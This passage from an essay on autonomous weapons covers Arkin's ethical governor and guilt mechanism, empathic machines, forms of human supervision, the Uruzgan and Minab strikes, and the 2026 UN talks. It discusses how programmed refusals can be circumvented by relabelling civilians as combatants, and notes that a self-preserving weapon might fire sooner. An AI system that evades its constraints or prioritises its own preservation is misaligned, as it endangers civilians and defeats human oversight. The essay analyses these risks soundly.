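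This rule has its own weaknesses. The weapon must work out who fired and at whom, in streets where shots echo and people may fire into the air at weddings. An insurgent could shoot from behind a family to draw fire onto them. The rule also gives every attacker the first shot, which may be acceptable when the only target is a machine, but probably not to a patrol relying on the robot for protection.

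No new treaty imposes any of these limits. By August 2026 the experts' draft contained no ban on targeting people and no longer restricted the weapons to striking objects that are military by nature. The ICRC objected to both gaps but still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that a conference of the existing treaty's members in November extended the discussions to 2028 without committing to binding rules. Any country can block a decision there, and activists accused Russia and the United States of preventing stronger language.

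### A variable called guilt

Arkin's group also tried to give a robot something like a conscience. Their "ethical adaptor" keeps a running score they call guilt. After each attack, the robot estimates how much harm it has done to civilians, its own side and civilian property, using its sensors and reports from people on the ground. If the harm is significantly greater than the robot predicted, the score goes up. Criticism from operators can also raise it.

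As the robot's guilt value rises, the adaptor switches off its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum value, the robot cannot fire, though it can still do jobs such as reconnaissance. The value never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the system.

In one simulation, a robot helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. Ground forces then found that it had killed two non-combatants, and a nearby building was badly damaged. The adaptor calculated:

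Guilt = 0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The first term is for the two deaths, the second for the robot's failure to predict them, and the third for the unexpected damage to the building. The factor of 0.75 reflects a mission of medium importance. The result was high enough to disable the bombs, so the helicopter attacked its next target with missiles. More non-combatants died, guilt reached the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled every weapon.

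Arkin and colleagues chose these weights arbitrarily, to show that the mechanism worked, but the weights still show that the adaptor mostly detects bad predictions, which is useful in a weapon but quite unlike remorse. The deaths contributed only 1.5 points, while failing to predict them contributed 37.5. If the robot had predicted exactly two deaths and gone ahead, it would have had no reason, by its own assessment, to add any guilt for them. A single casualty on its own side would have raised its guilt to the maximum. On a mission of high importance, the same attack would have produced 38.5 points instead of 57.75.

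The adaptor could not save the family in the toy-gun case, because it acts only after harm has occurred. It might save the next family, if somebody discovers that the guns were toys. If the robot continues to classify the people it killed as two fighters, it records no guilt. The robot does have one advantage over a soldier, because a soldier's anger may grow as a mission goes badly, while the adaptor can only make the robot less destructive over time, unless someone overrides it.

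### Understanding without concern

Other researchers, including Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, want machines to care about harm before they cause it. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the same university, Crable explains that developers have typically taught AI systems to predict people's emotions and respond with suitable sympathy. Human sociopaths can learn this too, and it hardly stops them from hurting people. Damasio argues that an empathic machine must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

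The threshold formula shows why understanding is not enough. Better understanding makes p more accurate, but K represents concern for harmless people. If K is zero, the threshold is zero, and a weapon that estimated a 1% chance that the mother was an attacker would shoot her. A weapon that recognised her love for her children could also help someone use them as bait.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used simulations to compare knowing about a partner's distress with caring about it. Each agent tried to keep its own internal state healthy. Some agents could observe that a partner was in distress. For others, the partner's distress also worsened their own state. In three simple environments, agents helped their partners only when the partner's distress affected their own state.

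*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats this kind of result as evidence that care emerges when an agent's own drives include another's condition. But agents that only observed a partner had no reason to help, since helping did nothing for the state they were trying to maintain. The designers could presumably have given them one by rewarding help directly. The experiment shows that information about suffering does not motivate a machine by itself, but it leaves open whether the motivation has to come from shared distress.

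Yoshida and Man also had agents infer a partner's hidden state from its outward signs, based on how their own states produced such signs. This applies simulation theory to machines, and it avoids the objection from Guarini and Bello because these agents have states of their own to use as a model. However, the method assumes that the two bodies work in similar ways, so a robot whose only problems were a low battery and a damaged wheel would have a poor model of a mother's fear.

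In 2019, Damasio and Kingson Man proposed building vulnerable machines that would treat certain internal variables as their health and try to protect those variables. For a weapon, this conflicts with Sassóli's argument, because a robot that tried to preserve itself would have a higher L and might fire sooner. If the robot shared only its own patrol's distress, its empathy would also raise L while leaving K unchanged, making it more dangerous to the villagers.

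The review *Artificial consciousness* describes another approach, in which a robot simulates pain and develops a kind of emotional contagion as a basis for empathy. A weapon that only came to share the mother's panic would be no safer than a soldier who did. The review also mentions a proposal to halt research on artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might suffer. If compassion has to be felt, the same concern could apply to a compassionate weapon.

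### Does compassion have to be felt?

It makes no practical difference to the mother and her children whether the machine feels anything, as long as it holds fire. Heller quotes the military ethicist George Lucas, who wrote that unmanned systems merely need "to be safe and reliable" and to follow the law.

Arkin and colleagues admit that they could not build compassion into their robot, because psychology offered too few models of how it works. But they argue that a robot that strictly obeyed the law would show compassion anyway, since lawmakers have already written much of it into the rules that protect civilians and the wounded. This is a reasonable point about behaviour, but it does not cover the German at Anzio, because the law did not protect him.

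Designers could write a rule for him too. A weapon might hold fire whenever an enemy soldier was alone, unaware of the weapon, and no immediate danger to anyone. If it could recognise these cases, it would spare every such soldier, whereas human soldiers spare only some. His survival therefore doesn't depend on anything feeling compassion for him.

Shany and Shereshevsky would still object. They accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might be more precise than soldiers and better at obeying the law, but they hold that the human freedom to refrain from lawful killing is fundamental to dignity and to keeping war humane. A rule to spare soldiers like the man at Anzio is decided in advance for a whole category, so he would live without anyone having considered him. He would probably care much more about surviving than about being considered. The objection therefore has most force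 when soldiers and machines would kill about the same number of people.

Rules alone also have a practical limit, because designers cannot foresee every situation. The psychologist Jonas Kaplan, whom Crable interviewed, says that a system flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated can also do harmful ones. Compassion can prompt a soldier to hold back in a case that no rule covers. But it does so unreliably, and there is no evidence yet that artificial feelings would guide a weapon any better.

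### Refusing a criminal order

Heller argues that designers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, even if its commander ordered a massacre. Some critics doubt that a machine could refuse such an order. Heller quotes Johnson and Axinn, who argued that robots have no basis for judging an order unlawful because they have no values of their own. But a weapon would not need values to follow this rule, just as a lift does not need them to stay still while its doors are open. Heller thinks such weapons would be an improvement on soldiers, who can choose to obey an order to kill civilians.

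The refusal would last only as long as the people who controlled the software wanted it to. In a 2009 book that Heller cites, Arkin proposed storing the law of war in a protected part of the robot's memory, which nobody could change without "special two-key permission". This would stop a single rogue officer, but not a government that held both keys and had decided on a massacre. If that government relied on soldiers, it would have to find enough who were willing to kill, but it could remove the refusal from every weapon it owned with one software update.

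The UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons wanted states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change the parameters of its own mission without human intervention. This guards against a machine rewriting its own instructions, but people could still rewrite them. An outside body could hold one of several keys needed to make such changes, although it is hard to imagine an army at war agreeing to that.

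A commander may not even need the keys, because he could leave the ban on attacking civilians in place and tell the weapon that every man in the village is a combatant. The governor would then allow the weapon to shoot them, for the same reason that it allows an attack on two children whom the sensors have labelled as fighters. If it did block the massacre, it would report which rule had stopped the attack to the same commander who had ordered the attack.

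## Whether a human supervisor keeps empathy in the decision

An army that has decided on a massacre can rewrite any rules programmed into its weapons, and Human Rights Watch has never relied on such rules. It wants people to keep control over the use of force, so that someone who can feel empathy for the potential victims takes part in the decision. But "human control" can mean several arrangements, and in some of them nobody looks at the people the weapon attacks.

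| Arrangement | What the supervisor does | If the supervisor has no time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Authorises each strike | The weapon holds fire |
| Veto | Watches, and can cancel a strike | The weapon fires |
| Limits set in advance | Chooses the area, the duration and the types of target | The weapon fires |

If the supervisor is busy with another screen when the mother starts running, the family survives under the first arrangement. Under the other two, the only ones that involve autonomous weapons, whether they survive depends on the machine.

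### The toy-gun case through a drone camera

A supervisor can feel for the mother only if he notices that she is a woman running after two children. He also has to know enough about the place to guess why she is running, and have time to think about it. To act on that empathy, he needs a working connection to the weapon and the authority to stop it.

A soldier in the street can hear the mother and may see her face, but an operator watching through a drone several kilometres away usually can't do either. He sees heads and shoulders from above, or at night perhaps only warm shapes, and may mistake children for adults if nothing nearby indicates their size. Surveillance drones don't normally pick up speech, so he would miss the words that Heller considers the best evidence when the guns look real. He would see only two figures holding rifles and a third running to join them, and Arkin's governor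 would allow the attack based on that same description.

On the other hand, the operator is safe and can wait. If the drone has been overhead for an hour, he may have seen the children come out of a house, swap guns and fall down pretending to be dead. The soldier comes upon the game halfway through and may have three seconds to decide. Sassóli's argument about robots therefore also applies to an operator in another country, provided no troops on the ground are depending on him.

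On 21 February 2010, an American drone crew at a base in Nevada spent hours watching three vehicles travel through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan, some miles from a special forces team that was depending on the crew. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported seeing children. According to a transcript that the Los Angeles Times obtained, the crew doubted this, and the talk shifted from children to adolescents. One person said that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

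Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, which were carrying civilians. The American military counted 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23, including two small boys. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the military's inquiry, blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the drone crew. The crew had more time than any soldier in the toy-gun case, and the analysts working with them had noticed the children. But the crew expected to find insurgents, and the analysts could not stop the attack themselves.

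### Forty-five seconds per target

Newer systems also suggest targets for people to approve. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic discuss Maven, an American program that searches large amounts of data for possible targets. They cite a report of people approving as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. They argue that approval becomes mechanical at this pace.

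Suppose that eight of the 80 suggestions are wrong, and that a supervisor needs five minutes to examine a target properly. In an hour, one supervisor can examine 12 targets, which will include only one or two of the mistakes. An army could employ seven supervisors to examine all 80 in that time, but commanders who want speed may prefer one supervisor who works faster.

Bo also worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too much. Heller accepts that much research supports this concern, but notes that people also sometimes reject good advice from machines without good reason. He concludes that people should be in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons, and out of it if we can. This is sensible if a weapon is equally reliable or unreliable in every situation. But a weapon that is reliable against tanks and unreliable around families would need a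 supervisor who knew which situation it was in.

The supervisor also has to keep watching after the target is chosen. Heller cites a 2024 New York Times report on a Ukrainian drone that locked onto a man and then flew itself, using its camera to track him. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it can lock onto a target that someone has chosen. But if an operator locks onto a child holding a realistic toy weapon, and the child throws it down while the drone is on its way, the operator has to notice and be able to call the drone off.

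### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how fast such systems can work. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published that November, reports that Maven, which Palantir supplies, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people were working at once and may have prepared some targets long before. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

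The cause is still in dispute. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The Next Web in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

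Human approval therefore did not prevent the error, whatever caused it. If the intelligence was outdated, the person who approved the strike may have seen only a building listed as military, and could not feel empathy for children without knowing they were there. If officials ignored warnings, somebody had the right information but lacked the time or authority to act on it.

Anthropic has refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons because it considers today's AI systems too unreliable. The Pentagon would not accept such restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026.

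### Killing people one never sees

Heller objects that arguments from compassion are based on a soldier close to the person he might kill, when much of the killing in modern war is remote. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates, and a pilot may bomb a building without seeing anyone inside it. Heller also mentions "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing who is there. If nobody sees the victims now, replacing the gunner with a machine would remove very little empathy from the decision.

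An opponent of autonomous weapons can accept this and conclude that remote killing is worse for the same reason. That position is consistent, and it does not use an existing fault to excuse a new one. But it makes the argument a criticism of much of ordinary warfare, including many lawful attacks.

Schwarz and Renic reply that even a soldier who fires without seeing his target understands what killing means and can take responsibility for it. This may make him more reluctant to fire without good reason, but he still will not know that a mother and two children are behind the wall.

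Drone crews are an awkward case for both sides because they work far from the people they target but may watch a person for days, and some of them suffer for it. In 2014 Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported that 4.3% of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators had symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder. A year earlier, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found that American drone pilots received mental health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for other differences between the groups. Operators also complain of long hours and changing shifts, so these figures are a poor measure of how much they feel for the people on their screens.

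Distress may also come too late to save anyone. Brandon Bryant, who operated cameras on American drones, has described seeing a small figure run round the corner of a building when a missile was already on its way. He thought it was a child. After the explosion, someone watching the same video told the crew it had been a dog.

There is some evidence of restraint too. Peter Lee, a British academic who interviewed Royal Air Force drone crews for his 2018 book *Reaper Force*, describes crews who held back from strikes because civilians were too close. The law often requires this, so it is hard to tell whether the crews acted out of compassion or obedience to the law.

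A clearer case comes from the fighting around Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in May 2023. A Russian soldier, Ruslan Anitin, was alone in a trench under attack from Ukrainian drones. He looked up at one and pleaded for his life with gestures. The Ukrainians dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to their lines and surrendered. The pilot saw Anitin only through a camera, but he understood the gestures and later told the Wall Street Journal that he had felt sorry for him. The law protected Anitin once he had clearly offered to surrender, but the Ukrainians also took trouble to help him do it safely.

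### The hunting of civilians around Kherson

Russian operators have used similar small drones very differently. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that, since July 2024, Russian drones had killed nearly 150 civilians and injured hundreds more along the Ukrainian-held bank of the Dnipro river in Kherson province. Operators had dropped explosives on people who were walking, cycling or travelling by bus, and had attacked ambulances.

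The Commission found that the operators could follow their victims on live video and had deliberately chosen civilians. It concluded that the attacks were war crimes and that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. That October, it extended its findings to parts of two neighbouring provinces and said more than 200 civilians had been killed. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion about Kherson in *Hunted From Above*, published in June 2025. Russia denies that its forces target civilians.

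These operators had almost everything a supervisor needs in the toy-gun case: a close view, time, safety and control of the weapon. They apparently lacked concern for the people they were watching, or had orders and loyalties that mattered more to them, and a supervisor who can recognise a frightened woman may likewise still choose to kill her. Russian soldiers also used the messaging service Telegram to post videos of attacks, which suggests that some of them enjoyed what they saw or were proud of it.

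This supports Heller's doubts about human mercy, but it is a weak argument for autonomous weapons, because commanders who wanted to terrorise the population could have programmed a drone to do the same. Human control did at least mean that a court could hold individuals responsible, and their own videos helped the Commission establish that they knew whom they were attacking.

### Must a person decide?

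Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, did not rest his case on the hope that people would usually behave well. He was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions when he reported to the Human Rights Council on autonomous weapons in 2013. Even if such weapons could be shown to save lives overall, he thought it might still be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill. His argument, which he developed in later essays on dignity, runs roughly like this:

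1. Before taking a life, someone should consider what is being lost and accept responsibility for it.
2. A machine cannot do this. It treats the person as an object that meets certain conditions for destruction.
3. Someone who faces a human attacker can appeal to the attacker's humanity and hope for mercy, even if the hope is usually vain. Someone who faces a machine has nobody to appeal to.
4. Killing by machine therefore violates the victim's dignity, even when the target is lawful.

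Anitin's plea to the drone shows that a victim can still hope for mercy from a distant attacker. But the victim must know about the attack, and the attacker must be watching. A family asleep in a house that a missile is about to hit cannot plead, whether a person or a machine chose the house. The first step is also harder than it looks, because an official who approves a target every 45 seconds can hardly consider each life. If Heyns is right, human approval alone is not enough, and much of what armies already do fails his test.

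Leveringhaus, who also values the freedom to spare an enemy, accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh it. Heyns's argument from dignity is less open to this kind of weighing. Schwarz and Renic also resist judging people and machines by the same standard of effectiveness. They deny that their position depends on idealising soldiers, and they find Heller's reminder that a human supervisor is "no panacea" useful.

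Heller calls his position consequentialist, meaning that he judges weapons by their results. He asks what moral argument remains against autonomous weapons if their unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than the predictable errors of soldiers. He considers it ethically problematic to reject a weapon that would reduce both civilian deaths and the unnecessary suffering of combatants. He says that he would gladly join the campaign against autonomous weapons if they turned out not to reduce these harms, but that no evidence could change the minds of opponents who object on principle.

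Casualty figures cannot refute principles about who should make a decision, but this is no great fault, because such principles are not predictions. Their defenders still have to say how many lives they would give up for them. Suppose that soldiers would wrongly shoot one family in ten in the mother's position, and a machine one in a hundred. If she cared only about her children's survival, she would choose the machine. Heyns could answer that a state's duties do not depend only on what its potential victims would choose. But with soldiers deciding, nine more families in every hundred would be wrongly shot for the sake of a principle that most of them would probably never have agreed to.

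The ICRC doubts that more advanced technology will bring better outcomes for civilians. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it observes that today's most technologically advanced conflicts have instead brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a fair warning about manufacturers' claims. But people chose or approved most of the targets in those wars, so the devastation is also a reason to doubt human control.

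### What states mean by control

Bonnie Docherty set out what Human Rights Watch wants from human control in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the UN talks in Geneva on 1 September. She asked states to keep a paragraph of the draft text with four components:

- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a person can assess whether its use is lawful and ethical.
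- Commanders limit its scale, targets, duration, area and number of attacks.
- Only a person can change its targets or the parameters of its mission.
- People can deactivate or neutralise it.

None of the four components would require anyone to look at the mother before the weapon fired. Human Rights Watch also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ban matters more to the family than all four components together because it would protect her from being targeted, but Docherty said it could wait for negotiations.

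The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. Humans would have to supervise the remaining autonomous weapons effectively and be able to intervene in time. Under such a treaty, the supervisor would mainly watch for mistakes in attacks on objects, such as striking a tank while a bus full of civilians is passing it.

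Governments disagreed about the human role until the last days of the experts' work. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the talks, shows that the chair moved four paragraphs that included this subject to an informal evening session. The draft from the previous December, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), had referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". When the chair presented the agreed report in September, he spoke of "control and human judgment". Docherty had asked states to use the word "human" with both terms, but in the agreed wording it seems to apply only to judgement.

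States also read the agreed words differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said they should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. At a preparatory meeting that September, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

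The review conference ended on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The 128 member states instead told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

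The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

Even a binding treaty might not have changed anything in Minab. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons leaves out programs that help people choose targets, and a treaty with the same scope would not limit how many strikes one person may approve in an hour.
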